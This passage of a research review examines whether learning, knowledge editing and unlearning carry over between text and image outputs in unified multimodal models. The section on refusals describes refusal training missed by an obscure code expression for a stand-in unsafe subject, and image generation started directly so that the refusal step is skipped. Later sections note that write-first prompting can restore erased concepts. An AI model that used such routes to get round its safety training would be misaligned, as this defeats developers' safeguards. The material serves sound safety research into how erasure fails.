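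Training changed only the language-model backbone, while the image encoders, decoders and all other components stayed frozen. This rules out the simplest explanation for the gap, that an image component stored the faces where text generation couldn't use them. Whatever the models learned about a name had to be in weights they also use to generate text. The models already had words for blue hair and red eyes, so they lacked the connection from the name to those words.

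Even so, knowledge in shared weights is a weaker condition than the case for a single edit requires. That case needs activations that both outputs read and that carry the concept. A transformer's activations depend on its input as well as its weights:

$$h_{\text{image}} = f_{\theta}(\text{name},\ \text{earlier visual tokens}), \qquad h_{\text{text}} = f_{\theta}(\text{name},\ \text{question})$$

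The weights $\theta$ are the same in both, but the training loss depended only on $h_{\text{image}}$. The backbone might retrieve a person's hair colour only once it has begun an image, so that $h_{\text{text}}$ never contains it. Or $h_{\text{text}}$ might contain it in a form that the text output layer can't turn into a word. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a forget loss on text would have little effect, because the model already fails to write the fact, and the model would still generate the face in images.

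Aerni and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised each portrait as a single picture tied to a name. They used 840 simple images, each showing a shape in one corner of a patterned, coloured background. Every shape, position, colour and pattern had its own made-up word, and each prompt combined four of these words. After training on 672 combinations, the models drew most of the other 168 correctly, so they had learned which visual feature each word referred to.

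The models still did badly when asked in text what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right corner in about 97% of its images, but when asked which corner a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It did better on words for shapes, scoring about 23% where guessing would give 14%, even though it drew shapes less reliably than positions. So how well a model draws something is a poor guide to how well it can describe it.

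Aerni and colleagues call the gap a fundamental property of current unified models, but it may instead result from how the models were trained. They were trained to turn names into pictures but not to describe what those names meant, and language models trained on "A is B" are known to fail to infer "B is A". Different training might narrow the gap without changing the architecture.

### A refusal that covers one name

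Aerni and colleagues also examined what the gap could mean for safety training, using feet as a harmless stand-in for an unsafe subject. They first trained Janus-Pro to associate pictures of feet with an obscure expression, like the code words some online forums use. They then trained it, on text alone, to refuse 110 requests for pictures of feet and accept 110 requests for other pictures. The refusal examples included ordinary wording and deliberate misspellings but not the obscure expression, because the imagined developer didn't know about it.

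Across three training runs, the model refused an average of 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the obscure expression. The second average is misleading because two runs never refused the expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. A developer who didn't know the expression couldn't tell whether their model would refuse it. When the researchers bypassed the decision whether to refuse and started an image directly, the model could still draw feet.

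This is good evidence that a refusal attached to known words can miss other names for the same thing, but weaker evidence that text and images store the concept separately. The training taught the model when to decline and didn't try to remove its ability to draw the concept. A model that writes only text might also fail to refuse an obscure synonym. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have taught a second model the expression's meaning in text before the refusal training, then checked whether the refusals spread further.

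Erasure is difficult in practice because a text list of forget examples contains only the names the developer thinks of, and the image generator may respond to other names for the same concept.

### Knowledge that is stored but hard to reach

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested whether a model can learn to describe things it can so far only draw. They taught three unified models 350 invented facts through pictures alone. For example, one picture showed the number on a fictional player's jersey, while its prompt gave the player's name but not the number. Each fact had about 25 pictures and belonged to one of seven categories, including badge shapes, flag stripes and book titles.

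They then measured the gap between the two forms of access:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{vis}} - A_{\text{text}}$$

$A_{\text{vis}}$ is the share of facts that the model draws correctly, and $A_{\text{text}}$ is the share that it states correctly when asked a text-only question. SenseNova-U1 had the widest gap. It drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but answered none of the questions about them correctly.

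In the next step, which Li and colleagues call alignment, the models also trained on written answers to questions about half of the facts, and on longer responses in which they drew the object, commented on the drawing and then answered. The tests after alignment used only the other half, which the models had learned only from pictures. In a further test, the models could draw the object before answering.

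| Model | Drawn correctly | Answered in text | Answered after alignment | Answered after alignment, drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

Guessing would score 16% on average, so before alignment only SenseNova-U1's text answers gave any evidence that it could recall the facts, mostly on a two-way choice about which of two countries is larger. The averages after alignment are still low, but some gains were large. SenseNova-U1's accuracy on badge shapes rose from 20% to 84%, and GLM-Omni's on flag stripes rose from 0% to 40%. The alignment examples contained nothing about the badges and flags in the test, so the models must have stored those facts while learning to draw them, and alignment made them accessible in text.

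After alignment, none of the three models answered any of the jersey-number questions correctly. When the models drew the jersey first, GLM-Omni answered 36% correctly, SenseNova-U1 20% and BAGEL 4%. Aerni and colleagues had tried something similar without success by asking ChatGPT-5 to visualize a poster before describing it, but ChatGPT-5 couldn't generate an image as part of its reasoning.

These results show that a model can still have knowledge of something it fails to describe. A model that can't answer questions about an erased logo may be able to draw the logo and then read the answers from its own drawing. Training the model to describe other logos might also restore the answers, even without any examples of the erased one.

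Models also often fail to use knowledge taught in text when they generate images. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, taught models written profiles of fictional characters, including their appearance and favourite fruit. They tested in text whether the models had learned the profiles, then asked for pictures that depended on that knowledge. Janus-Pro succeeded on 4% of the requests, BAGEL on 6% and BLIP3-o on 16%.

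BAGEL's score rose to 44% when it wrote out its reasoning before drawing. It could retrieve the word "strawberries" in text, and drawing strawberries from that word is easy. The gain came almost entirely from prompts that named the character. When the prompt listed attributes and the model had to work out which character to draw, the score rose only from 0% to 15%.

BLIP3-o may do a little of this retrieval without generating any text. Niu and colleagues decoded the extra learnable vectors that carry information from its language model to its image generator. Words for the character's other attributes were most probable in the middle vectors, and words for the correct fruit became more probable in the later ones. How much knowledge passes from text to images may therefore depend on how the two parts are connected as well as on how many weights they share.

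### Welsh learned in text

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, looked for the same kind of transfer with a whole language. They trained Janus-Pro on Welsh Wikipedia, using LoRA adapters that in practice changed only the shared backbone. Their measure of learning was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step:

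$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta}(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is token $t$ of a test text with $N$ tokens. On Welsh articles held back from training, perplexity fell 76%, from 40.7 to 9.6.

To test the images, Colasurdo and colleagues wrote 30 prompts in both English and Welsh, describing scenes such as a yellow school bus on a city street. They scored every picture by how well it matched the English wording. Before the training, pictures from English prompts scored 26.3 and pictures from Welsh prompts scored 10.7. Afterwards, the Welsh prompts scored 11.1, which closed 3% of the gap. Different Welsh prompts produced different pictures, but all resembled the generic landscape that the model produced from an empty prompt.

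The 3% is weaker evidence of separate stores than it appears, because the model may have learned the look of written Welsh and very little of its meaning. If so, it had hardly any knowledge to pass to the images. Predicting the next word of a Welsh encyclopedia doesn't require knowing that "llwynog" means fox. The trained model's Welsh was repetitive, and when Colasurdo and colleagues replaced pictures with English sentences and asked yes-or-no questions about them in Welsh, it answered 57.1% correctly, close to guessing. The 3% also comes from one training run.

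Pictures from English prompts barely changed after the Welsh training. Training Janus-Pro to draw in an anime style likewise raised its perplexity on ordinary English only from 13.71 to 13.78. Each run changed shared weights but left the other type of output almost untouched. This suggests that a developer may be able to erase a concept from images only, but that erasing it from text may not also remove it from images.

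### What happens after several training runs

That separation did not hold when Colasurdo and colleagues trained the same adapter in three consecutive runs. One sequence went from Welsh text to anime images to medical abstracts, and another swapped the two text runs. The table shows perplexity, so lower is better.

| After this run | Welsh text | Medical text | Ordinary English |
|---|---|---|---|
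| No training | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.71 |
| Welsh | 9.56 | 12.07 | 12.16 |
| Anime images | 4,634 | 140.2 | 229.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 40.80 | 8.67 | 12.14 |

After the image run, the model drew well in the new style but answered an English prompt with only blank lines. In the other chain, the same image run raised perplexity on ordinary English from 11.87 to 1,950. The medical training then repaired the model's English, though not its Welsh, and the model could again complete a sentence about the discovery of DNA's structure. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had stayed near 48% throughout, so most of that knowledge had survived the collapse but had become hard for the model to express in free writing.

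A developer who erased a logo from text and then from images in a second run could run into the same problem. If the model then wrote only blank lines, its residual rate in text would be zero because it would never mention Coca-Cola. Further training on unrelated text might restore the model's ability to write, and possibly its mentions of the logo too.

Colasurdo and colleagues traced the damage to the training objective, which placed no constraint on the output that wasn't being trained. A version that constrains both outputs is

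$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda_{\text{text}}\, D_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{\text{image}}\, D_{\text{image}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new material, and the two $D$ terms measure how far the model's text and image predictions have moved from those of the original model. Their earlier image runs used $\lambda_{\text{text}} = 0$. With $\lambda_{\text{text}} = 1$, perplexity on ordinary English ended at 13.53 instead of 229.8, and the model learned the anime style just as well. Perplexity on Welsh still rose to 168.8, because the original model knew little Welsh and so there was little to preserve.

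If the developer has already erased a logo from the model's text outputs, this remedy should hold the text predictions close to those of the edited model rather than the original. Matching the original could restore the logo in text, at least if the reference texts mention the brand.

### Damage in models that share more and less

*Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* compares four unified models and orders them by how much of the model text and images share. Chameleon and OmniDiffusion use one backbone for everything. Janus-Pro has separate visual encoders, while BAGEL also gives text and images their own feed-forward layers and shares only attention. In one test, the models learned a series of question-answering and captioning tasks, then learned to draw 19 specific people or objects from a few photographs each. The other test reversed the order. The table gives the average change, in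 points, on the output that wasn't being trained.

| Model | Understanding, after training on images | Ordinary images, after training on understanding | Personalized images, after training on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | −3.6 | −5.8 | −16.5 |
| OmniDiffusion | −2.4 | −1.0 | −10.0 |
| Janus-Pro | About 0 | About 0 | −4.5 |
| BAGEL | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The two image columns show scores for how well a picture matches its prompt. The last column is less exact than the others because it averages three drawn subjects for Chameleon and Janus-Pro and 19 for the other two models.

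Damage fell as sharing decreased, but sharing may not be the cause, because the four models also differ in training data, ability and how they generate images. BAGEL's zero in the first column follows from its design, since the image training changed only weights that it doesn't use for understanding. Janus-Pro is more informative, because its updates were about as large as Chameleon's and were entirely in the shared backbone, yet its average understanding hardly changed. Its results on some topics changed more, including a gain of 2.0 points on medical questions and a loss of 2.4 on driving questions.

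The Janus-Pro result seems to contradict the collapse that Colasurdo and colleagues found, since both experiments trained on images after text. The learning rate may explain some of the difference, because Colasurdo and colleagues used one ten times higher. The choice of test may explain more, because a test made only of short answers could miss such a collapse. In the Welsh chain, the image run barely changed the scores on three standard benchmarks, even though the model could no longer write a sentence.

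However, damage to the other output doesn't mean that the erasure has transferred to it. Chameleon's lower scores show that image training changed weights its understanding relies on, but not that it affected the same concept. In a model that shares many weights between text and images, an image edit could make the model's answers worse in general and still leave it able to describe the Coca-Cola logo.

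### From learning to erasing

These experiments all taught models something new or tested what they already knew, and none removed a concept. Their findings about learning may still apply to erasure, because both kinds of training work in the same way. Training with a loss on text favors any change that improves the text, and in the Welsh run the text improved while the images stayed the same. A forget loss on text could likewise change the text without affecting the images. The LLaVA experiment by Balaji and colleagues gives some support to this possibility, since unlearning changed the model's answers but barely changed its internal vectors.

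There is also reason to expect erasure to spread further between text and images than learning does. To answer a question about a logo, a model needs a path from the logo's name to words, and to draw it, the model needs a path from the name to visual tokens. Teaching the model one path doesn't create the other. But if both paths already exist and share a step, breaking that step removes the concept from both text and images.

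Whether such a common step exists probably depends on how the model learned the concept. Aerni and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on faces, with no text about the people. Knowledge added this late may be unusual. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, the score for the first personalized subject fell by 84% to 90% as the models learned 18 more, while ordinary image generation was barely affected by either kind of training. By contrast, the original training data contain both pictures and descriptions of famous logos, which could have produced one shared representation or two separate ones learned from different sources. The film posters are the only evidence here about pictures memorized before any fine-tuning, and they come from a model whose design is secret.

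Researchers could test this directly with the invented faces. They could teach Janus-Pro both to draw and to describe the same 600 people, train it to forget some of them in text alone, and measure how many of those it still draws correctly. Gao, Yang and colleagues come closer to this test than the teaching experiments do. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, they edit the facts a model gives in text and check whether its pictures reflect the edits.

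## Does an edit to the text side change the images?

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. Gao and colleagues built UniKE, a benchmark covering 2,971 edited subjects, to test knowledge editing on unified models. Most of the edits appeared in the models' text, but few appeared in their images.

### One edit from start to finish

Before the edit, a model completes "The color of the apple is" with "red". An editing method adjusts some weights in the language model until the answer is "blue". The model then gets an image prompt that mentions an apple but no color, such as "a photograph of an apple on a table". A prompt for a blue apple would not test the edit, because the unedited model could follow it too.

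A VQA judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, scores the picture. It is given a question ("What color is the apple in this image?") and a criterion ("The apple in this image must be blue"). It first describes the picture, then judges whether the picture strictly meets the criterion, so a red or green apple fails.

The apple edit is one of UniKE's 964 attribute edits, which change a subject's color, material, shape, size or pattern. Each comes with up to four image prompts of increasing difficulty, from the object alone to a product made from it, such as sauce from a blue tomato. The other 2,007 edits change relations, such as a person's occupation. For an occupation edit, the prompt might be for a photo of the person at work, and the criterion might be that the person wears a linebacker's uniform. Gao and colleagues left out relations that a picture can't show, such as citizenship.

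The experiments used Ovis-U1, OmniGen2 and the four-billion-parameter version of BLIP3o. All three generate images with a diffusion transformer, so the results are weaker evidence about Liquid or Janus-Pro, where the edited backbone would predict the visual tokens directly.

The three editing methods, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, treat a feed-forward layer as a kind of lookup table. An activation $k$ that represents the apple acts as a key, and the layer's weights $W$ turn it into a vector that carries facts about apples. The editor looks for a small change $\Delta W$ such that

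$$(W + \Delta W)\,k_{\text{apple}} \approx v_{\text{blue}}$$

where $v_{\text{blue}}$ is a vector that leads the model to answer "blue". MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and tries to preserve what the layers return for other keys. PMET calculates the new vector differently. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that other inputs hardly use, much like the null-space constraint that Wang and colleagues use for faces.

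AlphaEdit's restriction was too strict for BLIP3o and OmniGen2, whose language layers also prepare the conditioning for the image generator. Gao and colleagues explain that this extra work leaves fewer unused directions. They loosened the restriction by mixing AlphaEdit's projection $P$ with the identity matrix $I$, which restricts nothing:

$$\tilde{P} = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha) I$$

The parameter $\alpha$ was set to 0.7 for BLIP3o and 0.6 for OmniGen2. A strict limit on side effects could similarly leave little room for erasure in shared layers.

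### How many edits reach the images

The table gives the share of edits that succeeded. In the last two columns, the model first wrote out the information it had about the subject and then generated the image.

| Model | Editor | New fact in text | New fact in image | New fact in written reasoning | New fact in image after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | MEMIT | 59.8% | 8.7% | 43.6% | 24.4% |
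| Ovis-U1 | PMET | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| Ovis-U1 | AlphaEdit | 64.7% | 7.4% | 44.5% | 20.7% |
| BLIP3o | MEMIT | 68.9% | 15.2% | 45.5% | 16.3% |
| BLIP3o | PMET | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| BLIP3o | AlphaEdit | 77.9% | 16.1% | 61.7% | 17.3% |
| OmniGen2 | MEMIT | 58.3% | 8.7% | 44.6% | 12.2% |
| OmniGen2 | PMET | 76.2% | 11.4% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| OmniGen2 | AlphaEdit | 76.4% | 11.5% | 58.9% | 17.9% |

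The best image score without writing was 18.5%, for BLIP3o with PMET, where 76.3% of the edits succeeded in text. The paper's abstract gives the 18.5% alongside a text score of about 92%, but the 92% comes from OmniGen2 with AlphaEdit and covers only relation edits. The image score for that model and method on the same edits is 13.2%.

Even within one row, the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. The text score checks only the first token of the answer, and for the main results it uses the sentence that the editor was trained to change. When the sentence placed the subject in a realistic scene, the text score for attribute edits fell by roughly 70% on average. Image prompts always differ from the edited sentence, so part of the gap between the scores may come from the different wording rather than the different type of output. A fairer comparison would give the edited model the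 same neutral prompt for both a written description of the scene and a picture.

The headline averages also seem to leave out the harder image prompts. The reported numbers can be reproduced only if the averages include just the 959 simplest prompts for the attribute edits.

Whether an edit shows up in the images also depends on how well the model can draw the new fact. Shape was the hardest attribute to change in the images, even though the models could often recall the new shape in writing. Among relations, occupation was the easiest, because a uniform or a tool makes it visible, while the creator of a work was among the hardest. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models could draw the new fact when the prompt stated it outright, so it is unclear how many of the failures occurred because the edit didn't carry over to image generation.

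### Where the edit gets lost

An edit can change a text answer with a very small push. Let $h$ be the final activation before the model names the color, $\delta$ the change that the edit makes to it, and $u_{\text{blue}}$ and $u_{\text{red}}$ the output-layer weights for the two words. "Blue" beats "red" when

$$(u_{\text{blue}} - u_{\text{red}})^{\top}(h + \delta) > 0$$

If the two words were already close, a small $\delta$ in the right direction is enough to change which one the language model outputs. The diffusion transformer reads the language model's activations through different weights, so the same $\delta$ may have little effect on the image. A prompt for a photograph of an apple also never requires the model to name the color, so the model may never retrieve the new fact.

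Gao and colleagues measured how far 100 PMET edits shifted the conditioning vectors. They used cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way, and the size of the change relative to the original vectors.

| Measurement | Ovis-U1 | BLIP3o | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in direction at the language model's output | 0.003 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| Relative size of that change | 0.078 | 0.527 | 0.262 |
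| Distance at the image generator's input, drawing directly | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Distance at the image generator's input, writing first | 0.154 | 0.064 | 0.092 |

The first two rows compare the vectors position by position, and the last two compare averages over the whole sequence, so the numbers in the first two rows aren't comparable with those in the last two.

Ovis-U1 adds a frozen projection that reduces the language model's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,536 before they reach the diffusion transformer. In a summary for general readers, Gao and colleagues describe this as a narrow bridge that filters out most of the edited signal. The projection kept 34.8% of the signal's energy (its squared length) for PMET, and between 32% and 35% across the three editors.

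However, the projection is probably not the main cause. A random signal would keep 37.5% of its energy, since $1536/4096 = 0.375$, so the projection affects the edit almost as it would any other direction. The edit was also weak before the projection, with a relative size of only 0.078. A separate measurement after the projection gives 0.077, apparently with a different editor. The distance at the generator's input is also the same for Ovis-U1 as for OmniGen2, which has no such projection.

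A larger change at the language model's output doesn't guarantee that the images will show the new fact either. BLIP3o had by far the largest change, yet more than four fifths of its images lacked the new fact. Gao and colleagues conclude that the change must also point in a direction the image generator can use. They found no loss inside Ovis-U1's diffusion transformer, where the size of the change stayed within about 2% from block to block.

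### Writing the fact before drawing it

The last two columns of the results come from a procedure that Gao and colleagues call reasoning-augmented editing. A template first prompts the edited model to recall the relevant fact and describe how it would look. The model's answer then goes to the image generator together with the neutral prompt. Neither the template nor the neutral prompt contains the correct fact, so the model has to retrieve it from its edited weights.

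One edit to Ovis-U1 changed the pattern on a peacock's plumage from "iridescent eyed" to "floral". The edited model mentioned flowers, leaves and vines in its text, then drew a peacock with floral motifs on its body. When asked for a scarf inspired by the peacock, it drew a floral scarf.

With PMET, having Ovis-U1 write out its reasoning before generating an image raised its image score from 9.7% to 28.3%, the largest gain in the study. The written reasoning contained the new fact in 53.6% of cases, which means many correct descriptions didn't lead to a correct image. BLIP3o gained less than a point with the same editor, and its score on relation edits fell from 21.0% to 20.8%. Gao and colleagues suggest that BLIP3o's 64 learned query vectors compress the written text too much, whereas Ovis-U1 passes on the whole sequence.

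The distances fit this explanation, since writing before drawing increased the shift in conditioning more than eightfold for Ovis-U1 but only twofold for BLIP3o. However, any added paragraph would shift the conditioning, whether or not it contained the edited fact. To isolate the effect of the edited fact, the comparison would need an unedited model that also writes before it draws.

### Installing a fact and removing one

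A UniKE edit succeeds only if the image shows one particular new thing. An erasure succeeds if the old thing no longer appears, whatever replaces it. Suppose that each picture shows the new fact, the old fact or neither, and call the shares $n$, $o$ and $u$:

$$n + o + u = 1$$

UniKE measures $n$, the share of images that show the new content, while the residual rate of an erased concept corresponds to $o$, the share that still show the old content. For BLIP3o with PMET, $n$ is 18.5%, so $o could be anywhere from zero to 81.5%. For example, if an edit meant to turn red apples blue made all the remaining apples green, it would have removed red completely despite rarely producing blue.

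That is unlikely for apples, which Gao and colleagues say still come out red, but they don't publish how often the pictures still showed the original fact. The data for such a count may already exist, because the judge describes each picture before scoring it. Someone could search those descriptions for the original facts and compare the results with those for pictures from the unedited models.

The shifts in conditioning are better evidence about erasure than the image scores. If an edit hardly changes what the generator receives, the generator will probably produce much the same image as before. This suggests that a text-only erasure of the same kind would leave the Coca-Cola logo in most of Ovis-U1's images. The prediction is less certain for BLIP3o, because its language model changed more, and a shift too imprecise to produce a blue apple might still spoil an intricate logo.

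Some erasure methods are closer to editing than others. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure in diffusion models, distinguishes anchor-based methods, which map a concept to a substitute (for example "weapon" to "tool"), from anchor-free methods, which steer away from the concept without choosing a replacement. *EAR* is anchor-based, while ESD and Obliviate are anchor-free. UniKE's results are most relevant to anchor-based erasure. Even with these methods, the old concept can disappear without the substitute appearing, so a test has to check both that the concept is gone and that the substitute is present.

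### How writing first could help or undo an erasure

No experiment has combined concept erasure with having the model write a description before drawing, so the effect can only be inferred. Writing first could help if the developer has already erased the concept from the model's text. If asked to describe a can of Coca-Cola before drawing it, the model might describe a plain red can, and the generator might follow that description. But in the UniKE procedure the generator also receives the original prompt. If the brand's name alone is enough to produce the logo, leaving the logo out of the description may not prevent it. An operator could instead give the generator only the description.

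Writing first could also bring the concept back, as a chained request can, if the developer has erased it only from images or has only partly erased it from text. In UniKE, written reasoning gave better access to edited facts than ordinary sentences did, and lost only about a tenth of its accuracy when the subject was moved into a realistic scene. Reasoning might work equally well for facts that an erasure had only made harder to find.

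Let $w$ be the share of written descriptions that still contain the concept, and let $a$ and $b$ be the residual rates in images drawn from descriptions without it and with it. The overall residual rate is

$$r = (1 - w)\,a + w\,b$$

With invented values of $w = 10\%$, $a = 5\%$ and $b = 90\%$, the residual rate is 13.5%. That would be a large improvement for a model that draws the logo in half its images without writing first, but it would more than double the rate for a model that started at 5%.

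A developer could also try to train the benefit into the weights, since users of a released model can skip the written step. Niu and colleagues did this for reasoning. They gave BAGEL prompts such as drawing as many erasers as "3 - 2" and had it reason in writing before drawing. They then kept the pictures that BAGEL judged correct and trained it to produce them directly from the prompts. On one-step sums, its accuracy without writing rose from 7% to 29%. For erasure, the developer would keep only pictures without the logo. Training on those pictures would amount to using an image loss, with the text edit only supplying the training data.

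### From the image side to the text

UniKE seems to have no counterpart that edits a fact on the image side of a unified model and tests the model's text. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who taught models facts through pictures and compared their text and image outputs fact by fact. After training that mixed text with images, SenseNova-U1 correctly answered 44% of the questions about facts it drew correctly and 8% of those about facts it drew wrongly. Text and images may therefore depend partly on the same learning, although some facts could simply be easier in both.

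General ability seems to transfer in only one direction. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports experiments in which adding text or image-understanding data to a model's training improved its image generation, but adding image-generation data neither helped nor hurt its text or image-understanding abilities.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, tested both directions with the same concepts. They gave made-up names to 56 computer-rendered objects and taught them to BAGEL in only one way, either by training it to draw an object from its name or by training it to name the object in a picture. They then tested the other skill and calculated

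$$\text{transfer} = \frac{A_{\text{cross}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{direct}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{cross}}$ is accuracy on the untrained skill, $A_{\text{base}}$ is accuracy before any training, and $A_{\text{direct}}$ is accuracy after training on that skill itself. Transfer was 0.36 from drawing to naming and 0.54 from naming to drawing, a difference too uncertain to show that either direction is stronger.

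In one comparison, learning to draw helped BAGEL match a name to a picture but not produce the name. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 60% when it chose an object's name from four options. When the prompt listed no options and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to eight names, its accuracy was 14%, the same as before training. An image-side erasure might affect text just as unevenly. For example, the model might become worse at matching a logo to its brand but still be able to describe the logo from memory.

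Training BAGEL to name objects carried over to its drawings much better than the text edits in UniKE did, and the choice of layers doesn't obviously explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues found that BAGEL drew a recognizable object 33.9% of the time when they trained only its feed-forward layers and 7.8% when they trained only its attention layers, but UniKE's editors also change feed-forward layers. A more likely reason is that the naming examples included pictures of the objects, while the UniKE edits contained only words. The models and scoring also differ, so the comparison is loose. If pictures do explain the difference, a forget loss on questions about photographs of the Coca-Cola logo would do more to remove the logo from the model's drawings than a forget loss on text alone.

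## Does forgetting carry over between text prompts and image prompts?

Editing a fact or teaching a new one is only a proxy for erasure. Several groups have measured unlearning directly, but in vision-language models that output only text, so their experiments cover two of the four routes, text-to-text and image-to-text. Both routes end in the same output layer, so forgetting should carry over more easily between them than between a model's text and the images it generates. If forgetting doesn't carry over between these two routes, developers have little reason to expect it to carry over to generated images.

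*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first benchmarks with both text and image questions, built by giving faces to 200 invented authors. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced another, and several of the face-forgetting experiments use its invented profiles.

### Two questions about the same fact

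*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests each fact in a person's profile, such as a birthplace or an occupation, with both a text-only question and a question that includes a picture. It has 653 profiles, 500 of invented people and 153 of real ones. The questions are multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank, or requests for a longer answer.

Their alignment measure scores how consistently a model forgets or keeps the same knowledge under both kinds of question. Two average scores can't show this. Suppose a model still answers 40% of the text questions and 40% of the image questions after unlearning. These could be the same facts, or they could be entirely different ones, in which case a user who tries both kinds of question recovers 80%. For fact $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the model still answers the text question and 0 if it doesn't, and let $m_i$ be the same for the image question. A simple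 measure of disagreement over $N$ facts, and the share of facts that a user can still recover in at least one way, are

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|t_i - m_i|, \qquad U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max(t_i, m_i)$$

In the example, $U = (0.4 + 0.4 + D)/2$, so $U$ rises from 40% to 80% as the disagreement $D$ grows. Like any measure of consistency, $D$ is also zero for a model that has forgotten nothing.

In the unlearning experiments, LLaVA-1.5 was trained to forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people. In a preliminary test with gradient ascent, Wang and colleagues found that the model forgot when asked the kind of question used in training but not when asked the other kind. They describe this mismatch as common among existing methods. Preference optimization and a method that adds a KL penalty removed the most knowledge, especially in longer answers. NPO and gradient difference, which combines gradient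 ascent with a retain loss, better preserved the knowledge the model should keep.

Training on both kinds of question improved forgetting on both. Wang and colleagues combined the two losses with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is a two-term version of the weighted sum over routes. Balanced weights gave better alignment and steadier training, while extreme ratios led to convergence problems and poorer unlearning.

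Whether misalignment on this benchmark is a fault depends on the goal of the erasure. The null-space method for faces, from Wang and colleagues (a separate group), was designed to produce it, but the same result would be a failure for someone who wanted to erase the person completely.

### Training on one kind of prompt, testing on the other

The drawback of invented profiles is that the model learns them through brief fine-tuning just before it has to forget them. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* instead uses subjects that models already know. Its benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 real subjects, including people, landmarks, organizations and films, with facts from the public database Wikidata. The researchers kept only subjects that two families of models recognized both by name and from either of two pictures. They used one picture for unlearning and the other for testing, so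 a model couldn't pass by forgetting a single photograph.

The two versions of a question differ only in how they identify the subject. One asks for Taylor Swift's place of birth, and the other shows her photograph and asks where the person in the image was born. The training passages differ in the same way, so "image training" here still includes a written passage that states the fact without naming the subject.

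The main experiments compare four methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, each run once training all the weights and once training LoRA adapters. Gradient ascent and NPO make the true passage less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a passage with false facts over the true one. RT trains the model to refuse with answers such as "I don't know".

Before unlearning, the model answered 85.1% of the text questions and 82.6% of the image questions about the targets. To allow for the different starting points, the share of forgetting that carries over can be calculated as

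$$\text{share carried over} = \frac{1 - A_{\text{cross}}/A^{0}_{\text{cross}}}{1 - A_{\text{same}}/A^{0}_{\text{same}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy after unlearning and $A^0$ is accuracy before it. "Same" means the kind of question that matches the training, and "cross" means the other kind. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, and the shares follow from the published scores.

| Method | Text training: text questions | Text training: image questions | Share carried over | Image training: image questions | Image training: text questions | Share carried over |
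|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, all weights | 35.3 | 11.6 | 34% | 37.4 | 22.2 | 58% |
| NPO, LoRA | 23.1 | 7.2 | 32% | 24.2 | 15.9 | 64% |
| RT, all weights | 32.2 | 10.0 | 32% | 33.8 | 20.8 | 60% |
| RT, LoRA | 21.3 | 5.8 | 28% | 22.1 | 14.3 | 63% |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 30.0 | 8.4 | 29% | 30.2 | 18.3 | 59% |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 17.9 | 3.6 | 21% | 17.3 | 11.6 | 65% |
| DPO, all weights | 26.2 | 6.8 | 27% | 26.6 | 16.7 | 61% |
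| DPO, LoRA | 16.6 | 3.0 | 19% | 15.5 | 10.5 | 66% |

Forgetting carried over at least about twice as well from image training to text questions as from text training to image questions. After NPO had trained all the weights on text, the model said it didn't know exactly where Taylor Swift was born when asked about her by name, but correctly answered "West Reading" when shown her photograph. With LoRA, the asymmetry was much the same in Qwen3-VL-32B, a model four times the size, where 20% to 34% of the forgetting carried over from text to images and 60% to 64% from images to text.

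NPO removed the most knowledge in both directions. DPO with LoRA left the smallest difference between the two kinds of question because it removed the least knowledge of any method in the table. The size of the difference is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

Even in the strongest result, the model was far from forgetting the concept under both text and image prompts. After NPO trained all the weights on images, the model still correctly answered 45.2% of the image questions and 62.9% of the text questions. After text training, accuracy was highest on image questions, at 71.0%. Rewording the image questions raised the image-trained model's accuracy on them from 45.2% to 53.8%.

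The transfer from text to images looks even weaker when compared with the damage to other knowledge. UNLINK-VL also tests 500 related subjects that the model should remember. After gradient ascent on text that updated all the weights, accuracy on image questions about these subjects fell by 17.0 points, about twice the 8.4 points lost on the targets. For NPO that updated all the weights, the two drops were almost equal (11.9 and 11.6). RT with LoRA was the most selective, but the targets lost only 2.6 points more than the related subjects. Some of the loss on related subjects may come from facts they share with the targets, but most of the accuracy lost on image questions seems to come from general damage.

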